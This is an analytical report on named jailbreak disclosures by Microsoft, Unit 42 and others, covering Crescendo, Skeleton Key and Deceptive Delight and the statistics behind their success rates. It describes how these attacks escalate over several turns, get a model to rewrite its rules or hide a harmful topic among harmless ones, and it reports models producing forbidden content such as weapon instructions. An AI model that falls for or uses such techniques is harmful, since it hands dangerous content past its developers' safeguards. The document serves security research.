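# Named jailbreak disclosures by security firms: Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and similar cases

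## What a named jailbreak disclosure is and how its success rate is made

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Since 2024, several security firms, here meaning companies that sell security products or services and also publish research on attacks, have announced jailbreak techniques under names such as Skeleton Key, Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge. A named disclosure is a public report of such a technique. It usually includes a success rate, and the name and the rate are what most readers see. In October 2024, SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* reported that Deceptive Delight, a technique from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, succeeded 65% of the time on average across eight models.

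The 65% headline figure from Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight* is, on its own, very little help in judging the chatbot someone uses at work. Unit 42 numbered the eight models instead of naming them, switched off the filters that normally surround a commercial chatbot, and had another language model decide which responses counted as successes. Developers have since replaced the models of 2024, but jailbreaks have not gone away. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in the most advanced models available in August 2026.

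### Refusals and filters

Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of which explains things developers don't want the models to pass on. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for this information, but it generally doesn't remove the knowledge. Microsoft (2024), in an introduction to jailbreaks for its customers, says that most models have information on how to make a firebomb, but various safeguards keep it from the user. *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

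The simplest jailbreaks wrap the forbidden request in extra text and send it as one message. A multi-turn attack builds up to the request over several messages in one conversation, so that no single message has to look alarming. Most of the named techniques are multi-turn. A technique is transferable if it works on many models, and universal if it works for many kinds of forbidden request. An attack could transfer to every model on the market without being universal if it only got them to write insults.

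A deployed model usually has a content filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts or responses and can block them regardless of what the model would do. Unit 42 points out that filters have to be fast and are therefore much less capable than the models they protect. An attacker still has to get past both the filter and the model. Some developers add other safeguards. In mid-2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as classifiers combined with safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact.

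A test with the filters off therefore measures only the model's safety training. This is legitimate, since a business can run a model without any filter, and Unit 42 openly stated that the filters were off. But people who use a filtered product are using a different system from the one tested. In *Bad Likert Judge*, Unit 42 tried its next technique with the strongest available filter settings, and the success rate fell steeply. That result does not carry over directly to a given chatbot, because its operator may have chosen weaker settings.

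### From responses to a percentage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. It depends largely on the tester's decisions about what to ask, which models to ask, how often to ask, and what to count.

If the test requests are too mild, a model can answer them without doing anything its developer objects to, and the test still counts those answers as successful jailbreaks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied with it.

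The usual safeguard is a baseline, which is the success rate when the tester puts the same harmful requests to the model directly, without the technique. In the Deceptive Delight test, the baseline was 5.8%, against 64.6% with the technique, so the models refused nearly all of the plain requests. The difference is 58.8 percentage points. A firm that wants a bigger number can report the relative increase instead, so that a rise from 10% to 30%, which is 20 percentage points, becomes an increase of 200%.

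The number of attempts can matter even more. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so a request it refuses once may get an answer on the next try. Some testers count every attempt separately. Others count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works, which Chouldechova and colleagues regard as a different quantity under the same name. If each attempt on a request has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

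1 − (1 − p)^K.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. With 392 attempts, the limit per request in one published method, the chance rises to 98%, although the attack itself is no better.

Unit 42 ran each Deceptive Delight test case five times and averaged the results, which usually gives a lower figure than counting a case as a success if any attempt works. Its 65% therefore shouldn't be compared with an academic paper's "any of fifty attempts" figure. The plain request used as a baseline should also get as many tries as the technique. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to an older Llama model fifty times each, at a setting that makes responses more random, and got at least one success on 83% of them.

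Someone or something must also decide whether each response counts as a successful jailbreak. Unit 42, following an earlier survey, lists four options: human reviewers, a program that searches for telltale words, a classifier trained for the task, or a general language model that grades responses according to written instructions. Because people would take a long time to read thousands of responses, Unit 42 and many others use a language model, called a judge model.

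Word searches are the crudest of these methods. A common version counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including gibberish or a reply that merely translates the request. Nguyen and colleagues found one attack that scored 96.0% by this method and 2.7% when a judge model assessed whether the response was specific and convincing.

Judge models make mistakes too, and the effect on the ASR is easy to work out. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. Let α be the true share of successes, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The ASR one should expect to see is then

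T × α + F × (1 − α).

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time, and the judge correctly marks 90% of real successes but also marks 20% of failures as successes. The reported rate will be about 9% + 18% = 27%, and two thirds of the reported successes will be errors. The problem is worst when real successes are rare, because the judge then has more failures to mislabel.

A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still count many failed attempts as jailbreaks. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. On a set of 330 responses that left out plain refusals, one widely used judge agreed with the human label 85.5% of the time. Yet only 64.7% of the responses it passed as jailbreaks were jailbreaks according to the human labels. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how much a firm's ASR is inflated.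 Error rates can also differ between models or techniques, in which case even a ranking by a single judge is doubtful.

Where the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, somebody must also choose the threshold. In the Deceptive Delight test the judge model rated each response from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and again from 0 to 5 for quality, meaning relevance and detail. A success needed at least 3 on both scales. Here is an invented set of ten responses to show what hangs on that choice:

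| Responses | Lower of the two scores | Success at threshold 3? | Success at threshold 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No | No |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | No | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes, if the bar were lower; here no |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | Yes | Yes |
| **ASR** | | **60%** | **30%** |

The ten responses, and the danger they pose, are the same in both columns. Unit 42 acknowledges in its appendix that estimating an ASR is inherently subjective, and plots its results there at five thresholds, but the headline gives the result at only one.

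Finally, a single success rate for several models is an average, and an average of 65% could come from one model at 40% and another at 90%. Even when the firm publishes the spread, it is of little use to a reader who does not know which model is which.

### Why a jailbreak makes an awkward vulnerability report

Named jailbreak disclosures borrow some of their look from software security, where reports of weaknesses in other companies' products have had a settled form for decades. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Document*, a template from an American centre that coordinates between researchers and software makers, has fields for the product and its vulnerable version, what an attacker gains, a severity score, and the version that contains the fix. It also has a timeline covering first contact with the maker, the maker's response, the patch, and publication.

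The order of those dates reflects coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected companies before publication so that they can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers customarily waited a few months before publishing so that the flaw could be fixed. According to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, researchers commonly publish their own advisory the day the patch comes out.

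Many such flaws also receive a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a record must identify at least one affected product and should identify the fixed versions. An administrator can compare the version number in the record with the installed one and update if necessary.

Most of these fields are hard to fill in for a jailbreak. One technique may work on models from several developers, but only some of the time on each, because, as Microsoft notes, the same input will not always produce the same output. A model can therefore be more or less affected, which is presumably why the firms report a success rate. When a firm keeps the models anonymous, as Unit 42 did with Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge, the product field stays empty.

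Whether a jailbreak can be fixed is more contentious. NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues that CVE entries are for discrete, fixable weaknesses, whereas most attacks on AI models exploit either how a model normally works or the design of the system around it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful. They say that a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually do something about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The two positions are fairly close, because a developer can block a known attack without being able to point to a version in which the weakness is gone. Microsoft, for example, wrote in June 2024 that its filters now dealt with a particular example of its Crescendo attack, but that AI models were still susceptible.

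Severity has no agreed measure either. Microsoft argues that a jailbreak should have no severity of its own, because the same jailbreak could lead to a rude answer shown to one user or an automated action inside a company's systems. Two years later, Anthropic wrote that there was still no agreed framework and proposed a draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The draft scores four things that an ASR does not determine: how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it.

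OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy on assigning CVE numbers and directs reports of them to separate channels. The CVE rules are less clear. They define a vulnerability to include behaviour that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a model's refusals arguably amount to such a policy. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) instead proposes a new category, the "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

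There was no standard form, so each firm decided for itself what to include. Microsoft said in advance that it would notify affected developers before publishing future posts on jailbreaks. Each post would describe the technique, give test results, explain what Microsoft had changed in its own systems, and help others detect and limit the attack. Jailbreak reports are unlikely to get much closer than this to the way software vulnerabilities are disclosed.

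### The cases

The table below lists the disclosures by date. Microsoft is unusual among them because it is both a security firm and a company that serves AI models to customers. The Crescendo date is the paper's, as given in SC Media's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, and the headline claim comes from the summary in SoS-VO's *Microsoft's 'AI Watchdog' Defends Against New LLM Jailbreak Method*. The Skeleton Key date comes from ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* names no new technique, but applies the group's own two techniques and Crescendo to the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. HiddenLayer and NeuralTrust, in the last two rows, specialise in AI security.

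| Name | Firm | Date | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Microsoft | 2 April 2024 | Usually succeeds in fewer than ten turns; some versions reach 100% on the tested models |
| Skeleton Key | Microsoft | 26 June 2024 | Gets models from several developers to set aside their safety rules |
| Deceptive Delight | Unit 42 | 23 October 2024 | 65% average ASR across eight models within three turns |
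| Bad Likert Judge | Unit 42 | December 2024 | Raises the ASR by more than 60% on average over plain requests |
| Tests of DeepSeek with three existing techniques | Unit 42 | January 2025 | Significant bypass rates with little or no expertise |
| Policy Puppetry | HiddenLayer | April 2025 | A universal bypass for the major models |
| Echo Chamber | NeuralTrust | June 2025 | A multi-turn attack that works on leading models |

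## Crescendo and Skeleton Key: Microsoft's disclosures of April and June 2024

Microsoft's two disclosures of 2024 had most of the elements of later ones. In each, Microsoft gave a technique a memorable name, claimed success against well-known models, said it had told other developers, and offered advice on defence. But Microsoft also hosts other developers' models on its cloud service, Azure, and built its Copilot assistants on models from its partner OpenAI, so when it announced that a technique worked on an OpenAI model, it was also describing a weakness in products it sold.

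Both techniques came out of work that began with that partnership. In *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, recalls that OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft before the launch of Bing Chat in early 2023. Microsoft had about two months to release the chatbot, and people there remembered Tay, an earlier chatbot that Twitter users had quickly steered into racist messages. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's AI products to find weaknesses, looked for extra testers, and Russinovich became one. The testers found new jailbreaks every few days and listed them in spreadsheets. The Bing team added mitigations and passed its findings to OpenAI, so Microsoft had been reporting jailbreaks privately for about a year before it published one under a name.

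### Crescendo

Crescendo is a multi-turn attack in which the attacker begins with a harmless question on a related subject and asks for a little more each time, building on what the model has already written. Russinovich and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research discovered it independently while testing GPT-4, and Russinovich then tried it by hand on the main models over the Christmas holidays of 2023. Ahmed Salem joined them to study why it worked and wrote a program to automate it. Russinovich and colleagues posted their paper on 2 April 2024 and revised it twice. USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference, accepted it for 2025.

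The paper compares Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. The researchers found some direct evidence that the build-up matters. They gave Llama 2 70b, an open model from Meta, a three-step conversation that ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated from the model's word probabilities that it was 99.9% likely to comply after the full conversation, but 17.3% likely when they left out the first step. This is one mild example on one model, but it helps explain why a filter that reads each message separately would have trouble with Crescendo.

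Russinovich and colleagues first tested the technique by hand. They tried ten tasks on systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, making up to four attempts per task, and succeeded on nearly all. In two cases Google's Gemini produced the forbidden content, which then triggered a filter on its output. The researchers confirmed this by running the model without the filter and counted both cases as successes, although a Gemini user would presumably not have received the content.

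The paper's success rates come from Crescendomation, the automated version of the attack. GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages and adapts each one to the target's last reply. A run lasts up to ten rounds, and if the target refuses, the program withdraws the message and tries another, up to ten times. GPT-4 also judges the responses. A second GPT-4 judge checks the first one's reasoning, because the first sometimes found that a response completed the task but marked it as a failure for being unsafe. The second judge mainly recovers missed successes, which tends to raise the success rate. To catch false successes, the researchers read the highest-scoring responses themselves. In tests against GPT-4, the same model was attacker, target and judge.

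The researchers ran the program ten times on each of 15 tasks, which they chose after reading the companies' content guidelines. The tasks ranged from recipes for a toxin and an illegal drug to a blog post calling climate change a hoax and a profane rant. Every task succeeded in at least two of the ten runs on GPT-4 and at least six on Gemini Pro. Two tasks never succeeded on Llama 2 70b. The climate post succeeded nearly every time on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, but the toxin recipe succeeded in only about 30% of runs on GPT-3.5. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the tasks are blog posts.

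As a baseline, the researchers sent each task directly to each model ten times. Llama 2 70b refused every task and Claude 3 performed only one, but GPT-4 performed several without any attack. Each baseline attempt was a single message, while a Crescendo run could include ten rounds and several rewordings. The comparison therefore shows what a persistent attacker gains over someone who just repeats the question, but not how much of that gain comes from gradual escalation rather than extra chances.

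A better comparison uses 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, because the researchers also ran four earlier automated attacks on them. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Crescendo*, a short article about the work, give these results:

| Attack | GPT-4: average ASR | GPT-4: tasks with at least one success | Gemini Pro: average ASR | Gemini Pro: tasks with at least one success |
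|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The 56.2% and the 98% come from the same conversations. The last row looks odd because its two figures are identical for each model. That can only happen if every task either always succeeded or always failed, or if each task was run only once. If each was run only once, the "at least one success" columns would be unfair to Chain of Attack.

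The abstract turns these results into a different set of numbers. Russinovich and colleagues write there that Crescendomation achieves "29-61% higher performance" on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. The gaps in the table are 16 to 34 percentage points on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. The abstract's figures come out if one divides each gap by Crescendo's own rate. For PAIR on GPT-4, the calculation is

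(56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 ≈ 29%.

The gain is about 40% when measured relative to the rival's rate, which is how most people would interpret "29% higher". Unusually, the odd choice of denominator makes the technique look less impressive than the ordinary one would.

The results held up on a second public set of requests, HarmBench. On 100 tasks drawn from it at random, Crescendo had an average success rate of 63.2% on GPT-4 and succeeded at least once on 91% of tasks, against 38.9% and 70% for many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers then completed the nine remaining tasks by hand, so the technique could do more than the program's rate showed. They also took conversations that had worked on one model and replayed them on another. Most still worked to some extent, but less well than a conversation made for the target, and on a couple of tasks they almost never worked. The technique transfers better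 than any particular script, so blocking known scripts would not be enough to stop it.

These results still depend on the judge model. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge that it produced both false positives and false negatives, and on Claude 3 they found at least three successes that it had missed. Microsoft researchers had similar trouble in a later study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025). They ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each model and objective, but the judge model's verdicts did not always match their definition of success, so they repeated five attacks by hand. One of the models had "circuit breakers", a safeguard that had held a range of single-message attacks to an average ASR of 3.8% in earlier tests, but Crescendo got past it. That result supports the paper's broader point that developers had been building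 defences mostly against single messages.

### What Microsoft told other developers, and what it changed

In its April 2024 blog post on Crescendo, Microsoft said it had quickly shared its findings with other developers so they could check whether they were affected and act as they saw fit. According to the final version of the paper, Russinovich and colleagues reported the technique to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, supplied worked examples and the automation tool, and held back publication for three months. No company complained or asked for a delay, and one, which the paper doesn't name, worked with them to improve its filters.

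The paper doesn't date these reports. If the three months ended with the first version of the paper, the reports were sent around the start of January 2024, almost immediately after the holiday tests. That is possible, and would be consistent with Microsoft's use of the word "quickly".

Microsoft also updated the software behind its Copilot assistants and adapted its input filters to read the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. It reported that the filter change alone "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo", even with the detectors unchanged, but gave no figure. Microsoft also added AI Watchdog, an AI system trained to recognise attacks. Because the Watchdog is separate from the chatbot, instructions that mislead the chatbot should not affect it.

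It is hard to say how well this worked. In June 2024 Microsoft still regarded models as susceptible, and Russinovich said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed" because it is inherent in how current models work. A year later Russinovich and Salem wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's April 2024 description of an input filter that covered the whole conversation. Perhaps they were considering only published research on defences, or perhaps the filter proved less useful than it first seemed.

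### PyRIT

Microsoft released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, a free program for finding weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of interchangeable parts. One part connects to the model under test, another alters the prompts, and another scores the responses. A component called an orchestrator combines them into an attack, and can use a second language model to carry on a whole conversation with the target. A tester can therefore replace the target or the scorer without changing the other parts. PyRIT includes both Crescendo and Skeleton Key, along with attacks from other research groups.

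PyRIT's developers demonstrated it on Gandalf, a game from the security firm Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The game has ten levels, each with stronger defences than the last. Using GPT-4o to write the messages, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues say that Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations, but the 100 probably refers to products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports just over 80 operations up to October 2024, covering more than 100 products.

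Outsiders who doubt a published success rate can use PyRIT to run the same attack on another model or with a stricter judge. PyRIT also gives a working attack to anyone with access to a model. Its developers write that it "lowers the barrier to entry" for such attacks, which they mean as an advantage for security researchers. Microsoft evidently decided that this advantage was worth the risk, and Russinovich and colleagues make the same argument for publishing Crescendo.

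### Skeleton Key

Russinovich found Skeleton Key while trying out Meta's new Llama 3. It asks the model to amend its rules, rather than drop them, so that they allow what they previously forbade. If the model agrees, the user can ask for forbidden content directly, whereas Crescendo has to approach it gradually. Russinovich at first thought the technique exposed a gap in Meta's safety training, but it also worked on models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic, although some needed a modified request.

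Russinovich first presented Skeleton Key as "Master Key" in a talk at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and the podcast of 19 June 2024 still used that name. Microsoft published the full announcement, *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, on 26 June. Microsoft wrote there that it had told the affected developers before publication, but did not say when. Russinovich had already explained the method on the podcast in enough detail for a listener to try it, so if the developers were told only shortly before the 26 June post, the public learned of the method first.

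Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024 and named seven models on which it worked:

- Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta)
- Gemini Pro (Google)
- GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI)
- GPT-4o (OpenAI)
- Mistral Large (Mistral)
- Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic)
- Command R Plus (Cohere)

It labelled the first two "base" and the others "hosted", without defining either word. "Base" probably means that the model ran without the extra layers of a hosting service. The word often means a model that has had no safety training, but it can't mean that here because the Instruct version of Llama 3 has had some.

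The requests included explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship". This claim is nearly circular, because a model that refused would not be an affected model. Microsoft did not say how many requests it sent, how often it repeated them, or who judged the responses. It also gave no baseline or attack success rate.

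The missing count matters even if every attempt succeeded, because "complied fully" could describe eight attempts or 100. Suppose the testers sent one request in each of the eight areas and all eight worked. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of eight successes in a row is p^8, or about 5% at p = 0.69. A technique that fails almost a third of the time could therefore still produce a perfect record. After 100 successes in a row, the same reasoning would rule out a success rate much below 97%.

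GPT-4 was the exception, resisting unless the tester put the request in the system message, which contains the standing instructions that an application's operator gives the model. Ordinary chatbot users usually can't edit this message, but people who use the model through its programming interface can. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of system messages from user messages was working. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the newer GPT-4o, which also accepts system messages, was on the list of affected models.

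One journalist tried the technique after the announcement. TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* reports that Gemini complied with a request for instructions to make an incendiary weapon and that ChatGPT refused. Gemini's response confirms that outsiders could reproduce the effect on at least one product. ChatGPT's refusal is harder to interpret, because OpenAI might have blocked the technique by then, the journalist might have been using GPT-4, or the model might have happened to refuse on that occasion.

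Microsoft's response relied mostly on filters. It used Prompt Shields, a filter that looks for attacks in user input, to detect and block Skeleton Key on the models it managed in Azure. Prompt Shields was on by default for models that Azure hosted as a service, and Microsoft advised customers to choose the strictest setting, but it published no figure for how often the filter caught the attack. Microsoft also changed the software behind Copilot and added the technique to PyRIT. It advised customers to filter inputs, filter outputs, write system messages that tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its rules, and monitor for abuse. It named an Azure product or service for three of these four measures, and also recommended Microsoft Defender for Cloud and Microsoft Purview to security teams.

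Dark Reading's *Dangerous AI Workaround* reported that Microsoft had "fixed the problem in Azure". Microsoft was a little more careful, saying it had "addressed the issue" in Azure with a filter and changed Copilot to "mitigate the impact". Nobody should have read this as a repair of the models themselves, given what Russinovich had said on the podcast a week earlier.

Skeleton Key requires legitimate access to the model, and Microsoft wrote that it did not bring other risks, "such as permitting access to another user's data, taking control of the system". Microsoft had said much the same about Crescendo. Many headlines about "hacked" chatbots left out this important limit. But Microsoft was describing only the jailbreak itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that AI agents have higher privileges and access to outside tools, which increases the possible impact of an attack.

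### Measured rates and a list of models

Microsoft made a stronger claim for Skeleton Key than for Crescendo, but gave weaker evidence for it. Russinovich and colleagues reported that Crescendo often failed, and on which tasks. Their paper also describes the mild requests, the generous number of retries and GPT-4's marking of its own answers, so readers can object to any of these. Microsoft said that Skeleton Key worked on everything, for seven models, but gave no figures that readers could recalculate. They could check the claim only by trying the technique themselves.

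A list of affected models is still useful, because a single good example proves that a model can be jailbroken. A company running Mistral Large in June 2024 learned from the post that it needed to act. But the list can't support a comparison between the seven models, or between Skeleton Key and any other technique. Even so, Bullwinkel and colleagues later described both Skeleton Key and Crescendo as "highly effective" against a wide range of models, citing the Crescendo paper but no source for Skeleton Key.

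## Deceptive Delight: Unit 42's test of October 2024

Unit 42's post of 23 October 2024 on Deceptive Delight gives success rates for eight models but doesn't name them. Four months earlier, Microsoft had named the models affected by Skeleton Key without giving success rates.

Unit 42 is the Palo Alto Networks group of threat researchers and security consultants. Its name refers to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. The researchers study how attackers work and help improve the protections in Palo Alto Networks' own products, while the consultants help companies prepare for breaches and recover from them. Palo Alto Networks now advertises more than 300 consultants and over 1,000 engagements a year, so chatbots are presumably a small part of the group's work.

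### The technique and the "attention span"

Deceptive Delight places a harmful topic among harmless ones in a short conversation. The model then often produces harmful content as part of an otherwise pleasant text. Unit 42 presents the technique as related to Crescendo and other multi-turn attacks, but simpler and with far fewer turns.

Unit 42 attributes the effect to models' limited "attention span", their capacity to process and retain context over a stretch of text. It compares a model to a person who skims a detailed report and misses a warning.

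Unit 42 asserts this explanation without testing it. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, because three turns of conversation are not much text. ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models*, a news report on Deceptive Delight, also describes many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker gives the model a large volume of question-and-answer pairs. Models that could process that much text could also process a short story.

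A looser version is more plausible, in which the model perhaps retains the harmful topic but gives it too little weight. "Attention" is also a technical term for the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next word, and researchers can measure these weights in open models. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured them in four open models for three kinds of jailbreak, though not Deceptive Delight, and compared the attention a harmful request received during an attack with what it received on its own. In one model, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of an attack to about 0.3 at the end, and the other models showed the same pattern.

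Microsoft's researchers offer a rival account in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was processing a harmful or a benign answer, then applied it to answers that Crescendo had extracted. The classifier marked less of the harmful answer as harmful when the model had more of the preceding conversation in view. On this account, the model represents the harmful part as harmless because of what came before, rather than overlooking it. Deceptive Delight could easily work the same way.

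If the attack works by distracting the model, adding harmless topics should raise the success rate, at least up to a point. Unit 42 varied the number of harmless topics and got success rates between 60.5% and 68.6%, with no steady rise, and it describes the differences as not significant. This is weak evidence against the "attention span" explanation. It is weaker still because the responses became less relevant and detailed when there were more harmless topics, which lowers the success rate by itself and could hide an increase in distraction.

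### How Unit 42 arrived at 8,000 cases

Unit 42 wrote 40 harmful topics by hand. They fell into six categories that AI companies commonly use: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "dangerous". For each topic it made five versions of the attack, with different harmless topics or a different number of them. It ran each version five times on each of eight models, some open and some proprietary. The total is

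40 topics × 5 versions × 5 runs × 8 models = 8,000.

Each model therefore went through 1,000 conversations, 25 for each topic.

Unit 42 also sent the topics to the models directly, mainly to check that the topics were harmful enough for most models to refuse. These baseline requests succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the technique. Unit 42 does not say how often it repeated the direct requests. The gap shows that the whole procedure works much better than a direct request, but not which part is responsible. A more informative control would have asked for the same harmful content over three messages, without the harmless topics. If that had worked nearly as often, persistence rather than camouflage would explain the technique's success.

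Unit 42 deserves some credit for averaging over five versions. Many researchers try several settings of an attack and report the best one, which can greatly overstate how well a technique works. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR, one of the automated attacks that Microsoft had compared with Crescendo, in nine settings on a small open model. The best setting succeeded on 69% of requests, but the average over all nine was 39.7%. Unit 42's 65% is an average over different harmless topics, but only for the conversation length at which success usually peaked.

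The technique's success rate varied widely between models, from 48% of attempts to 80.6%, according to SC Media. Models that answered more of the direct requests also tended to be more susceptible to the technique. One would expect this if some developers had trained their models to refuse more firmly, but eight models are too few to support a strong conclusion.

Success rates also varied by subject. Violence had the highest rates on most models, while sexual content and hate had much lower ones. Unit 42 suggests that most models have stronger guardrails for those two subjects, but warns that its choice of topics, or the way the judge model rates severity in different categories, may have biased the comparison. With 40 topics in six categories, the average category has fewer than seven, so one or two badly chosen topics could noticeably shift its result. Unit 42 does not say how many topics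 each category had. More topics about hate and fewer about violence would probably have produced a lower headline figure from the same models.

### What the judge counted

Unit 42 set its threshold for both harmfulness and quality at 3, which it calls the "mid-point" of the scale, to avoid overestimating or underestimating the technique. The summary at the top of the post gives the scale as 1 to 5, which makes 3 the middle score, but the description of the method gives it as 0 to 5, which has no middle score.

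In Unit 42's chart of the five thresholds, the success rates are highest at 1 and 2 and much lower at 5. The rate for only the most harmful and detailed responses is therefore well below 65%, but Unit 42 printed no exact numbers with the chart. Unit 42 still deserves credit for the chart, because it lets critics of the threshold see how the results change at other levels.

Unit 42 did less to check the judge itself. It cites one study in which a judge model agreed with the correct label 90.7% of the time, and another in which the model Unit 42 used correlated most strongly with human judges. Neither study tested this model with Unit 42's instructions on Unit 42's responses, and Unit 42 does not report comparing the judge's ratings with human labels.

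The baseline allows a rough check. Suppose that the same judge marked the direct requests. Only 5.8% of those responses passed, so the judge can't have wrongly passed much more than 5.8% of the failures among them, even if every pass was a mistake. If it was equally careful with the Deceptive Delight responses, and caught every real success, the true rate α satisfies

0.646 = α + 0.058 × (1 − α),

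which gives α ≈ 62%. If the judge also missed some real successes, the true rate would be higher. On these assumptions, the headline is inflated by two or three points at most.

The weak point is the assumption that the judge was "equally careful" with both sets of responses. Most responses to the direct requests must have been refusals, which are easy to classify. Deceptive Delight produces texts that touch on a harmful topic in varying detail, and judges can disagree completely about such texts. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, an older jailbreak that also hides a request in fiction, on 150 combinations of request and model. A classifier trained for the purpose found no successes, while a judge model found 56. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the Deceptive Delight responses, so the 65% may be too high by far more than two or three points, or too low.

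### How precise is the 65%?

The precision of a test with 8,000 cases depends on how much new information each additional case adds.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the relevant statistics for tests of language models. If n attempts are independent and a share p of them succeed, the standard error of p is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times as large. With p = 0.646 and n = 8,000, the standard error is 0.53 points and the margin is about ±1 point. The success rate would then be between 63.6% and 65.6%.

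But the 8,000 attempts cover only 40 topics, with 200 attempts on each. If a model readily describes one crime and refuses to describe another, we learn little about a third by repeating the first two requests. In the extreme case where all 200 attempts on a topic had the same outcome, Unit 42 would have only 40 independent observations. The margin of error would then be about ±15 points, for a range from 50% to 79%.

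The true figure lies between these two. Attempts on the same topic can't be fully independent, since some categories had much higher success rates than others. They can't be identical either. All eight models faced the same 40 topics, so if the topic alone decided the outcome, their success rates would have been equal, but they ranged from 48% to 80.6%. Miller describes the corrected standard error as a "sliding scale" between the two extremes. Of the three real tests Miller analysed, one had a corrected error roughly twice the naive one, and another had one roughly three times as large.

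Survey statisticians use a simple approximation for such cases. Let ρ measure how similar the outcomes within a topic are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. With 200 attempts per topic, the 8,000 attempts are worth about

8,000 / (1 + 199ρ)

independent ones. Unit 42 did not publish results by topic, so ρ is unknown, and the two middle rows below are only illustrations.

| Similarity within a topic (ρ) | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% margin |
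|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 383 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 132 | ±8.2 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±14.8 points |

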